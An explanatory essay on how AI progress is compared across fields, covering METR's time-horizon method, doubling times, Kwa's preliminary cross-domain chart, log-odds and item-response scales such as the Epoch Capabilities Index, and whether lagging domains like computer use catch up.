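# How fast AI improves on different benchmarks, and whether lagging domains catch up

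## What is being compared, and where does the catch-up claim come from?

AI systems improve at very different speeds in different fields. Their results in contest mathematics, for example, have improved far faster than the reliability of Tesla's self-driving software. Forecasters have to judge whether the slower fields will stay slow or are at an earlier stage of the same progress and will catch up later. In mid-2025, a rough chart of progress in several fields and a handful of readers' comments on it made the catch-up idea more specific by suggesting that fields that started lower had grown faster.

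### Benchmarks and time horizons

Researchers usually measure AI progress with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. In the podcast interview AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, says that models usually do very poorly on a new benchmark, developers iterate, and the benchmark eventually becomes saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. The frontier is the best result any system has achieved up to a given date, so a weaker model released later does not lower it.

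Percentages from different benchmarks are hard to compare because the benchmarks may differ greatly in difficulty. A system that scores 60% on both school mathematics problems and a set of office chores is not necessarily equally skilled at both. In March 2025, METR published a paper, led by its researchers Thomas Kwa and Ben West, that measured AI performance as a length of time instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models, explains the method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to its chance of success, which falls from nearly 100% on short tasks to nearly 0% on long ones. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve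 crosses 50%.

A trained bookkeeper, for example, might need a minute to file a receipt, an hour to reconcile a month's bank statement with the ledger, and two days to close a small shop's books for the year. Suppose an AI system files almost every receipt correctly, reconciles the bank statement correctly in half of its attempts, and almost never closes the year without a serious error. Its time horizon for bookkeeping is one hour, even if it finishes each reconciliation in forty seconds, because the horizon is based on how long the task takes the bookkeeper.

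METR says the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often take it to mean how long an AI system can work unattended. It says AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

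METR's professionals start each task without prior context, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project would often finish sooner. A long task must also be one connected piece of work. A set of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still counts as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could split it up and finish in an hour.

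Saturation also affects time horizons. When a system succeeds on nearly every task in the suite, there are too few failures to locate the 50% point precisely. METR has warned on its page since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The doubling time is how long the frontier time horizon takes to double. If a horizon grows by some factor over a number of years, then:

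doublings per year = log₂(growth factor) ÷ years

doubling time in months = 12 ÷ doublings per year

A horizon that goes from one hour to eight hours in a year has doubled three times, or once every four months. A claim that fields with short starting horizons grow faster means that their horizons double more often. Suppose one field's horizon rises from one minute to eight while another's rises from two hours to four. The first field has grown faster because its horizon doubled three times and the other's doubled once, even though it gained only seven minutes and the other gained two hours.

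### Kwa's preliminary chart

The tasks behind METR's March 2025 paper came almost entirely from software and AI research, which left other kinds of work largely untested. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, a Gradient Updates essay, discusses why so many short tasks still aren't automated. According to the essay, the most important reason is probably that time-horizon estimates are very specific to their domain, and it is unclear how far they apply to other work.

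Filling this gap with METR's original method would have been expensive. In *All of Thomas Kwa's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his forum posts, Kwa wrote that METR had already spent more than $150,000 timing people on its tasks, and that its next measurements depended on finding realistic tasks that already had human data. For contest mathematics, he suggested a rough analysis in which someone guesses how long an expert would need for each question. He warned that the results would be a poorer guide to real work than the software results.

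In the same period Kwa guessed that horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks, which companies can train a model on directly because a program can score the answer. He expected ability on more realistic tasks to keep doubling at the long-run pace of about every seven months. He thought this split would end at some point, perhaps when companies learned to train on realistic tasks, but had no idea when. Until then, the gap between the two kinds of tasks would widen.

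The chart followed in mid-2025. Kwa, in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, his running series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, set METR's software tasks beside benchmarks from other fields and labelled the result preliminary. The other fields were:

- contest mathematics, from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a test for strong high-school students;
- science questions at graduate level, from a benchmark called GPQA;
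- questions about the content of videos, from Video-MME;
- Tesla's driving system;
- computer use, from OSWorld, in which an AI system operates an ordinary desktop computer by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard.

The time horizon for software was about an hour and a half. Mathematics, science, video and driving had horizons of roughly the same length, while the horizon for computer use was about a hundred times shorter. Rates of improvement differed much more than the horizons did. Kwa wrote that mathematics contests had improved about 50-fold in the last year and Tesla's self-driving only 6-fold in three years, with METR's software tasks near the middle of the range.

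Those two figures cover different periods, so to compare them we convert each to a doubling time. A 50-fold gain in one year is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 doublings, which gives a doubling time of roughly two months. A 6-fold gain over three years is about 2.6 doublings, or about 0.9 a year, which gives a doubling time of about 14 months. On these numbers, mathematics was improving more than six times as fast as driving.

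Measurement error alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. In a later list of the method's limitations, Kwa put the error bars on METR's horizons at about a factor of two in each direction. Suppose the start and end of both lines were off by that much, in whichever directions shrink the gap most. The true gain would then be 12.5-fold instead of 50-fold in mathematics (3.6 doublings a year) and 24-fold instead of 6-fold in driving (1.5 doublings a year), so mathematics would still be improving more than twice as fast. The errors in the chart are probably larger than a factor of two, however. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, the fuller post that revised Kwa's preliminary figures in July 2025, warns that the data for many of the benchmarks are less robust than those in the original software paper.

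Readers in the thread found faults in the chart. One pointed out that it gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a horizon of about 5,000 minutes on video questions, although the longest videos in that benchmark run for an hour. Kwa traced this to a unit conversion error that had inflated the video figures 60-fold, and thanked the researcher Ryan Greenblatt for catching it. The same reader objected that models did about as well on long videos as on short ones, which would mean that video length doesn't measure difficulty and the horizon has little meaning. Kwa agreed. He then redrew the chart using results for individual questions, and lengthened the estimated time for questions that many people get wrong. Mathematics moved closer to the other fields, so at least part of the earlier gap had come from the method. Kwa wrote that the new data also made it clear that the science benchmark had saturated.

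Another reader questioned whether Tesla belonged on the chart, arguing that the comparison should use the best system in each field and that Tesla was a notorious laggard. The reader said data from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, would be closer to the frontier. Kwa said he would love to have Waymo data, but the figures he could find went back only to September 2024 and covered crashes and injuries, not disengagements, when a human has to take over. The objection still holds, because the 6-fold figure describes one company's product over three years, and self-driving as a field may have improved at a different rate.

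### The two comments, and three claims inside them

Two further comments asked what the chart's unequal speeds implied about future progress. One reader was struck by a "regression to the mean" pattern, in which domains with a lower starting point had been growing faster and most of those that started with longer horizons had grown more slowly. The reader wondered whether this "catchup growth & drag on leaders" would hold over more time and more types of task. Another noticed that every benchmark except OSWorld now lay within a factor of three of the others, and asked, "Does this imply that the progress in every benchmark is likely to slow down?"

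These two observations are closely related. If mathematics and driving both stood at exactly 60 minutes today, then at the rates Kwa reported, mathematics would have stood at 1.2 minutes a year ago and driving at about 33 minutes. Because mathematics grew faster and ended level with driving, it must have started lower. Among fields that have already bunched together, the link between a low start and fast growth is therefore a matter of arithmetic, and it gives no independent reason to think that the next low starter will rise as quickly. It remains to be explained why the fields were bunched in 2025, and whether that reflects something about AI or only Kwa's choice of benchmarks.

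The "factor of three" spread within the group is also imprecise. If each horizon may be off by a factor of two, two fields with identical true horizons can appear a factor of four apart, so nobody could have said with confidence which field in the group was ahead. Computer use had a horizon a hundred times lower, a gap too large for errors of that size to matter, which makes it the natural place to look for catch-up from 2025 onwards.

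Regression to the mean and catch-up growth are different things, though the first reader used the terms almost as synonyms. In regression to the mean, an extreme measurement tends to be followed by a less extreme one because the first was partly due to chance. Kelly and Price (2005) note that this appears whenever repeated measurements correlate less than perfectly. Catch-up growth is faster growth in domains that started lower, after allowing for measurement error.

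OnlineStatBook's *Regression Toward the Mean* illustrates the effect with trainee pilots. A pilot who flies an extremely clean manoeuvre probably had some luck as well as considerable skill. That luck will probably be gone the next time, so the next manoeuvre tends to be worse, and an instructor who praised the pilot in between may wrongly blame the praise. Benchmark scores can be misread in the same way. If the first systems tested in a field scored too low because there were few tasks or the testing software was clumsy, a later, fairer measurement will look like rapid progress even if the underlying ability grew at an ordinary pace.

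The comments also run together three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- AI improves at different rates in different domains.
- Domains that start lower grow faster.
- When the scores of different domains converge, progress as a whole is slowing.

Kwa's figures bear most directly on the claim that rates of progress differ between domains. Rates could differ without any catch-up, as in his own earlier guess, which had well-defined tasks pulling away from realistic ones. Catch-up also doesn't require a slowdown. If progress in computer use speeds up while mathematics keeps its pace, the gap between their horizons narrows and the average rate of progress rises. Convergence brings a general slowdown only if progress in the leading fields slows. Checking for this requires following each field over time, because the gaps between fields on a single date don't show whether the leaders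 are slowing.

METR's fuller comparison, published in July 2025, covered nine benchmarks with better data and a more careful method. But it included few domains with short horizons, and METR wrote that it did not know whether such domains would see "catch-up growth or stagnation".

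## How can gains on different benchmarks be put on one scale?

Whether fields that start with low scores improve faster depends partly on how improvement is measured. Suppose a computer-use benchmark rises from 12% to 45% in a year while a mathematics benchmark rises from 90% to 98%. Computer use gained about four times as many points, but the two fields may have improved equally. Researchers commonly measure such gains in percentage points, log-odds, time horizons, or a single ability score estimated from many benchmarks.

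### Percentage points and log-odds

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks solved, so gains can be compared in percentage points without extra data. This comparison assumes that every point represents the same amount of progress, which is rarely true. Systems far too weak for a benchmark all score near 0%, and systems far too strong for it all score near 100%, however much their abilities differ. Between those extremes, how fast scores rise depends on which tasks the designers picked. If a fifth of the problems need the same trick, the first system to learn it gains 20 points at once.

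Converting scores to log-odds stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6, so going from 90% to 99% is a slightly larger gain in log-odds than going from 50% to 90%.

Four hypothetical benchmarks on which AI systems improve at the same pace show how far the two scales can diverge. On each, the time horizon doubles three times in a year, and each doubling adds 0.6 to the log-odds of success, about the average on METR's software tasks. Over the year the log-odds rise by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, which multiplies the odds by e^1.8, or about six. A system that starts at 12% has odds of 12/88, or 0.14. Six times that is about 0.82, or a score of 45%.

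| Score at the start | Score a year later | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 5 | 1.8 |
| 12% | 45% | 33 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 86% | 36 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 98% | 8 | 1.8 |

Equal progress raises scores fastest in the middle of the percentage scale and slowly near 0% and 100%. In percentage points, the benchmark that started at 12% seems to be catching up with the one that started at 90%, because the gap between them shrinks from 78 points to 53. The benchmark that started at 1% seems to be falling behind the one that started at 50%, because that gap grows from 49 points to 80. Both impressions come from the scale, since the underlying progress is equal. The example assumes all tasks on a benchmark are equally long. Real benchmarks mix short and long tasks, which spreads the rise over more time, but scores still move slowly near 0% and 100%.

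Log-odds also have weaknesses, which are worst for scores near 0% or 100%. On a test of 200 questions, a system that improves from 98% to 99% gets only two more questions right, which could be luck. But its log-odds rise by 0.7, as much as if its time horizon had more than doubled. A perfect score has infinite log-odds. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, though, a system that makes no mistakes scores 95%, and its log-odds are only 2.9.

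One unit of log-odds also doesn't represent the same improvement on every benchmark. A small improvement takes a system from failing most tasks to solving most of them if the tasks are about equally hard, but it moves the score much less if they range from trivial to nearly impossible. To compare benchmarks, researchers need to know how quickly success falls on each one as tasks get harder.

### From log-odds to a time horizon

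METR's time horizon uses human working time as the measure of difficulty. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated it by fitting a logistic curve:

success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here, t is the time a task takes a human, h is the AI system's time horizon, and β is the slope. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success by β. With β = 0.6, a system with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

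The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, or log-odds of 1.39. At β = 0.6, a system reaches 80% on tasks that are 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon. The system with a one-hour horizon at 50% therefore has a horizon of about 12 minutes at 80%.

We convert a gain in log-odds into doublings of the horizon by dividing it by the benchmark's slope, β. This puts benchmarks with different slopes on one scale, provided longer tasks are harder for AI systems and each doubling of length adds about the same difficulty.

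*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Alexander Barry, METR, 2026) describes how METR fits the curve to its software tasks. Each AI system attempts about 230 tasks, typically eight times each. METR then finds the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Many tasks are variants of one another, so METR groups them into about 80 families and gives each task in a large family less weight. To estimate the uncertainty, METR refits the curve many times on random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts.

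The logistic curve is a convention from exam design, and other shapes are plausible. METR mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that success might decline exponentially with task length, as it would if a task were a chain of steps with the same chance of a fatal mistake at each one. A system with a one-hour horizon would then succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and fewer than 1% of eight-hour tasks. The two curves nearly agree around 50% but differ greatly on tasks much longer than the horizon, so claims about what a system can do half the time are safer than claims about what it can do rarely.

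### METR's shortcut for overall scores

METR's July 2025 comparison across fields used mostly published results and almost no new experiments. For some benchmarks, scores are available for individual tasks or for easy, medium and hard groups, which is enough to estimate both the horizon h and the slope β. Many have only one overall percentage, which isn't enough to estimate both, because a long horizon with a gentle slope can give the same average score as a shorter horizon with a steep one.

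METR therefore assumed that β was 0.6, its average on the software tasks. It then used the estimated human times for the benchmark's tasks to find the horizon at which the curve's predicted average score matched the observed one. A longer horizon always raises the predicted average, so only one horizon fits, and METR found it by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

A benchmark might have three tasks that take a person 5, 20 and 80 minutes. For a system with a 40-minute horizon, the tasks are three doublings shorter, one doubling shorter and one doubling longer than the horizon. The predicted success rates are 86%, 65% and 35%, which average 62%. A system that scores 62% on this benchmark therefore gets a horizon of 40 minutes.

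If the true slope were twice as steep, at 1.2, the same 62% would correspond to a horizon of about 34 minutes, so using the wrong slope causes little error. The error is much larger for a system that scores 90%, where the shortcut gives a horizon of about 6.4 hours and the steeper slope gives 2.4 hours. This is because 90%, unlike 62%, is far from the middle of the benchmark, so the estimate requires a guess about tasks far longer than any it contains.

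METR checked the shortcut on benchmarks for which it had more detailed data. On METR's own software tasks, the shortcut's horizons were usually within 25% of the original ones and always within a factor of two. The shortcut did worse on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark whose slope is much steeper than 0.6. It made the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini much too long and the growth trend too steep. This is a serious problem for comparing growth rates, because a wrong slope can make a field seem to improve faster or slower than it did.

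Guessing needs a separate correction. A system that knows nothing scores about 25% on questions with four options. The usual remedy is to add a floor, c, to the curve:

success = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

METR set the guessing rate c to one divided by the number of options, and to zero for open questions. For the AIME mathematics contest, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it used 1/1000. The correction matters most for weak systems. A system that scores 40% on four-option questions has a real success rate of only (40 − 25) / 75, or 20%. If the questions are equally long and β = 0.6, ignoring guessing would make the estimate of that system's horizon about three times too long. Early systems in a field would then look too strong, and the field's later growth too slow.

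METR also allowed for human failures on some benchmarks. People completed about 72% of the tasks in OSWorld, the computer-use benchmark, so METR divided the recorded times by 0.72. The result estimates the total time people would spend if one after another tried a task until somebody succeeded. METR didn't adjust the times for its own software tasks, because many of the human failures on them had causes that don't apply to AI systems, such as a lack of effort or relevant expertise. METR says this difference may bias its software horizons downwards compared with those in other fields.

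To get a growth rate, METR fitted a smooth trend through only the systems that set a new record. It measured the doubling time only where the trend fell within the benchmark's range of task lengths, excluding the shortest and longest 2%. This guards against the errors in the three-task example, though METR says many individual horizons still lie outside that range.

### When length doesn't predict difficulty

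If longer tasks aren't harder for AI systems, β is close to zero and the time horizon has no useful meaning. Dividing by a small β turns small differences in score into large differences in horizon. A gain of 0.5 log-odds is less than one doubling of the horizon at β = 0.6 but five doublings at β = 0.1. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if β was below 0.25 for more than half of the AI systems. At β = 0.25, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28.

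Video questions failed this test, as a reader of Kwa's chart had suspected. On Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If we take one minute and 45 minutes as typical lengths, the log-odds of a correct answer fell by about 0.8 over five and a half doublings, or roughly 0.15 per doubling. METR calculated that, on this trend, success would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, which doesn't mean the system can do 17 hours of a person's work.

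Irrelevant footage in long videos might hide a real link between length and difficulty. METR tested this with CG-Bench, a benchmark that records how much of each video a viewer needs to see to answer the question. It ran OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on all 3,000 questions. The success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the necessary footage, but the margin of error included zero. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more reasoning steps, since a question about an hour-long film may still depend on two or three moments.

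Price was no better as a measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model had no significant relationship with what the jobs paid. METR had expected one because the work resembled other software benchmarks, where the time humans take does predict success. A plausible measure of difficulty may therefore fail for AI systems even in a familiar field.

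GPQA Diamond, a selected set of the GPQA science questions, is harder to judge. Questions that took human experts longer appeared to be harder for GPT-4 Turbo, an early system, but time made little difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored near the top. The link had faded as the benchmark became saturated, and METR dropped the affected results. One possible cause is mistakes in the answer key, which METR proposed to investigate. A strong system's few remaining failures would then be on the faulty questions, regardless of how long those took experts. The link is also uncertain for GPT-4 Turbo, because the test has few questions and a narrow range of times.

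In a case like this, the percentage score is more informative than a horizon. It shows that newer systems answer more questions correctly, but we can't use it to compare that improvement with a doubling of the horizon in software.

### How reliable are the software horizons?

METR's software tasks have the best data of any field compared here, but the horizon still depends on statistical choices. A LessWrong essay from December 2025, *How to game the METR plot*, illustrates this with an early result, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated horizon of 59 minutes. The model succeeded on almost 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, but its estimated horizon was under an hour because it failed every task between two and four hours long, which pulled the whole curve down.

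A METR employee commented on *How to game the METR plot* that many other curves also fit the data reasonably well and give the same exponential trend. This applies to growth over several years. The horizon of any single system is still in doubt, and so is any growth rate based on a few recent systems.

Barry tried a range of alternative curves in March 2026. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic system released the month before, reasonable methods gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and a factor of two at 80%. Barry also found that, under the standard curve, a system could get a longer horizon by doing worse. When he changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. This happens because unexpected failures on easy tasks make the curve slope more gently, and a gentler curve reaches 50% later.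 METR had already corrected a related software mistake that made all the curves too shallow, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

Barry left out a family of tasks, fitted curves to the rest and used them to predict the results on the missing family. The curve with the same β for every AI system predicted best. This partly supports METR's use of a fixed slope within one set of tasks, but it doesn't justify using 0.6 for another benchmark, as LiveCodeBench shows.

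Errors in the human times may matter more than the choice of curve. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts were within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses were within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded times are probably too long by chance, another case of regression to the mean, so a system that completes those tasks gets credit for longer tasks than it did. A rough correction for this lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40% but made little difference for systems before Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. If the correction is right, METR's data somewhat exaggerate the newest systems' growth, though METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

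Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026) tests the assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. It reanalyses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using the logistic curve with one slope for all systems as a baseline. It then fits two models in which each doubling can add a different amount of difficulty, as long as longer tasks never become easier on average.

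The simpler model replaces the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that all AI systems share. The more complex model also estimates a separate difficulty for each task, so two tasks that take humans ten minutes can differ in difficulty, and it allows tasks in the same family to resemble one another. It also accounts for the fact that repeated attempts by the same system on the same task tend to have the same outcome. If attempts were independent, the baseline would predict identical outcomes in about 60% of sets of attempts, but the actual figure was 83%, so eight attempts at one task provide much less information than eight separate tests.

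In both models, difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rises roughly with the logarithm of the time humans take, as METR assumed. A system that improves slightly can therefore jump from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes. The next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, takes much more improvement.

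Nguyen and Fithian compared the two new models with the baseline on task families held out of the fitting. They used four measures of prediction error and three ways of weighting the tasks, and both new models did better than the baseline on all 12 combinations. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these systems' new horizons were outside METR's original margins of error. For most individual systems, the difference in accuracy was inconclusive. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves were almost the same.

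A field can seem to speed up, and so to catch up, simply by crossing a flat stretch. AI systems that went from 3-minute to 30-minute software tasks gained more than three doublings with little real improvement. If computer-use tasks had a similar flat stretch, systems could also gain doublings rapidly there. But Nguyen and Fithian fitted their curve only to METR's software tasks, and another field may have its flat stretch somewhere else or not at all. They warn that the curve could also bend again for tasks longer than METR's current ones.

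Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted each system's estimated ability instead of its horizon and rescaled the result, it matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. They suggest that METR's chart may work better as a measure of general ability on these tasks than as a literal measure of time. They also assume that the tasks represent real software work and that human completion times are meaningful, but other critics have questioned both assumptions.

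### An ability score from many benchmarks

An ability score relies on item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. These methods estimate the difficulty of the exams and the ability of the students together, from the pattern of results. They don't require data on how long tasks take humans.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to AI. Their equation resembles METR's:

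score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the AI system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A system scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Systems that have taken more than one test link the benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and system A scores 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. On this scale, A is 2 units above the easy benchmark and level with the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 2 units more difficult. System B has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 73%, which puts it 1 unit above A. We can predict that B would score about 95% on the easy benchmark.

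The researchers solved the same kind of puzzle for 179 AI systems and 38 benchmarks at once. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs of system and benchmark. Their program started with every capability and difficulty at zero and adjusted them until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. It didn't use release dates or the computing power behind each system, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

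This method became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI updates as new results appear. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. To keep the estimates stable, Epoch includes a system only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, the range where scores are most informative about ability. Epoch now calculates a range of plausible values for each system as well as a single best estimate.

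The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Since the zero point is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 23°C isn't 15% hotter than 20°C.

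Differences in slope show how much a benchmark's design can affect how fast AI appears to improve on it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4. A system needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI reports since September 2024, going from 20% to 80% would take two and a half years on WeirdML and about 11 months on ARC-AGI. Someone who saw only the percentages, or only the log-odds, would think AI was improving almost three times as fast on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML.

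The ECI is closely related to the time horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula linking the two on about 60% of the AI systems that had both measures, then tested it on the rest. The ability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to test. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives a conversion of about five ECI points per doubling of METR's horizon at the time the index launched. A straight line on the ECI and an exponential curve in time horizons can therefore describe the same progress.

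The ECI's main weakness for comparing fields is that it gives each system only one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. A single score across fields hides such differences, which are needed to test whether lagging fields catch up. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics, but it can do this only for fields with enough benchmarks that have been run on enough of the same AI systems.

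The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count almost twice as much. Very new benchmarks tend to look harder than they are, because most systems score near zero and there is little information about where scores would start to rise. Developers can train their systems to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the index may then overestimate those systems' ability.

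### The y-axis problem

All four scales are open to an objection known as the y-axis problem. Critics argue that benchmark data can usually show which of two systems is better, but not by how much. If the units on the vertical axis of a chart of ability over time are arbitrary, so is the shape of the line. Stretching the top of the scale can turn a slowdown into steady growth, and squeezing it can turn steady growth into a slowdown, without changing the order of the systems.

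Epoch AI says a ten-point gain on the ECI should in theory be equally impressive at 100 and at 140, but warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. Critics reply that these equal units come from the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. Another curve might fit the scores about as well and place the systems at different distances from one another. Benchmark designers also choose tasks that are difficult for current systems, so a steady rise in the index may partly reflect how they choose new tests.

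Although minutes are a real unit, each doubling of a time horizon needn't represent the same gain in ability. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found shows that it doesn't on METR's tasks. Some critics also believe that the time a person needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of a task, so a time horizon that doubles every few months would reflect steady rather than accelerating growth in ability. The same data fit either description, so the choice depends on what a forecaster wants to know. Someone who wants to predict when AI systems will complete week-long projects can use the horizon directly, without settling what ability is.

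The objection is harder to avoid when comparing fields, because the scale may be distorted differently in each one. In Kwa's preliminary chart, AI was improving more than six times as fast at mathematics as at driving. If the units alone explained that gap, one doubling in driving would have to represent more than six times as much progress as one doubling in mathematics. A distortion that large is possible over a short stretch, as the software tasks between 2 and 30 minutes show, but it is less likely to last over many doublings. Smaller differences, such as doubling times of four months and five months, could easily come from the scale.

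## How fast have mathematics, science, software and office work improved?

By mid-2025, the best AI systems had reached similar levels in contest mathematics, graduate-level science questions and programming. In its July 2025 comparison, METR put their horizons on benchmarks in these fields at between 50 and just over 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months.

Within that range, a horizon that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year, and one that doubles every two months grows 64-fold. Mathematics was near the fast end. On Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME contest, the horizon doubled about every three months, or 16-fold in a year. Kwa's preliminary chart had shown a 50-fold gain, so mathematics' lead shrank once METR had better data. METR's own software tasks were in the middle, with a doubling time of about four months since 2024. The doubling time for Tesla's driving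 system was about 20 months.

### Where the 2025 human times came from

The estimates of how long tasks take a person varied widely in quality across the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Source of the human times |
|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | Professionals attempted most tasks; METR estimated about 24 of the 170 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | OpenAI's annotators estimated the time for an engineer who knew the code |
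| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | Kwa used his own typical times on similar problems: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard |
| MATH (contest problems) | Kwa timed himself on 28 problems and got 24 right |
| Mock AIME (contest problems) | METR divided up the exam's three-hour limit |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Two experts recorded a time for each question |

Results can depend heavily on how task length is estimated, as with Mock AIME. Students have 180 minutes for 15 questions, and METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. If the times rise by the same percentage with each question, the first takes just under five minutes and the last about 24. METR then divided each time by the chance that a strong student, who would score about 10 out of 15, gets the question right. It put that chance at 98% for the first question and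 10% for the last. The last question therefore counts as a task of about four hours, which is longer than the whole three-hour exam.

The adjustment is reasonable, since 24 minutes understates the difficulty of a question that nine in ten strong students fail. But it also widens the range of task lengths between the first question and the last from fivefold (2.3 doublings) to almost 50-fold (5.6 doublings). A system that works its way up the exam therefore gets credit for 2.4 times as many doublings over the same period. Without the adjustment, the same results would give mathematics a doubling time of about seven months, which is longer than that for METR's software tasks.

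METR also tried AIME results from other sources, which showed even faster growth than Mock AIME. It suspects this is because those results lacked scores for models from early 2024. It is fairly safe to conclude that mathematics improved quickly, but whether it improved faster than software depends on choices such as which AIME results to use.

### Software since mid-2025

METR has since measured software again with a larger set of tasks. METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also removed or rewrote tasks with confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes, and it switched to different testing software. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems, which changed the doubling times:

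| Period | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new figure for the whole period still uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR didn't retest. Progress from 2023 onwards looks faster on the new tasks because they lowered the estimated horizons of older systems and raised those of newer ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR believes the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

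Revising the tasks and using a somewhat different selection of AI systems shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a month, although the individual systems hadn't changed. The margin of error on the new estimate runs from 107 to 161 days. Because a careful revision within one field can shift the estimate by about a month, a gap of that size between two fields is weak evidence that one is improving faster.

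The figure of 89 days may be too low for two reasons. METR's March 2026 correction reduced the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, but taking 20% off the end of two years' growth lengthens the doubling time only to about 93 days. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks may matter more. The frontier crossed most of it between May 2024, when GPT-4o was released with a horizon of about five minutes on the new tasks, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. Growth after that point avoids the flat stretch. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, which is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months, though two systems are too few to establish a rate.

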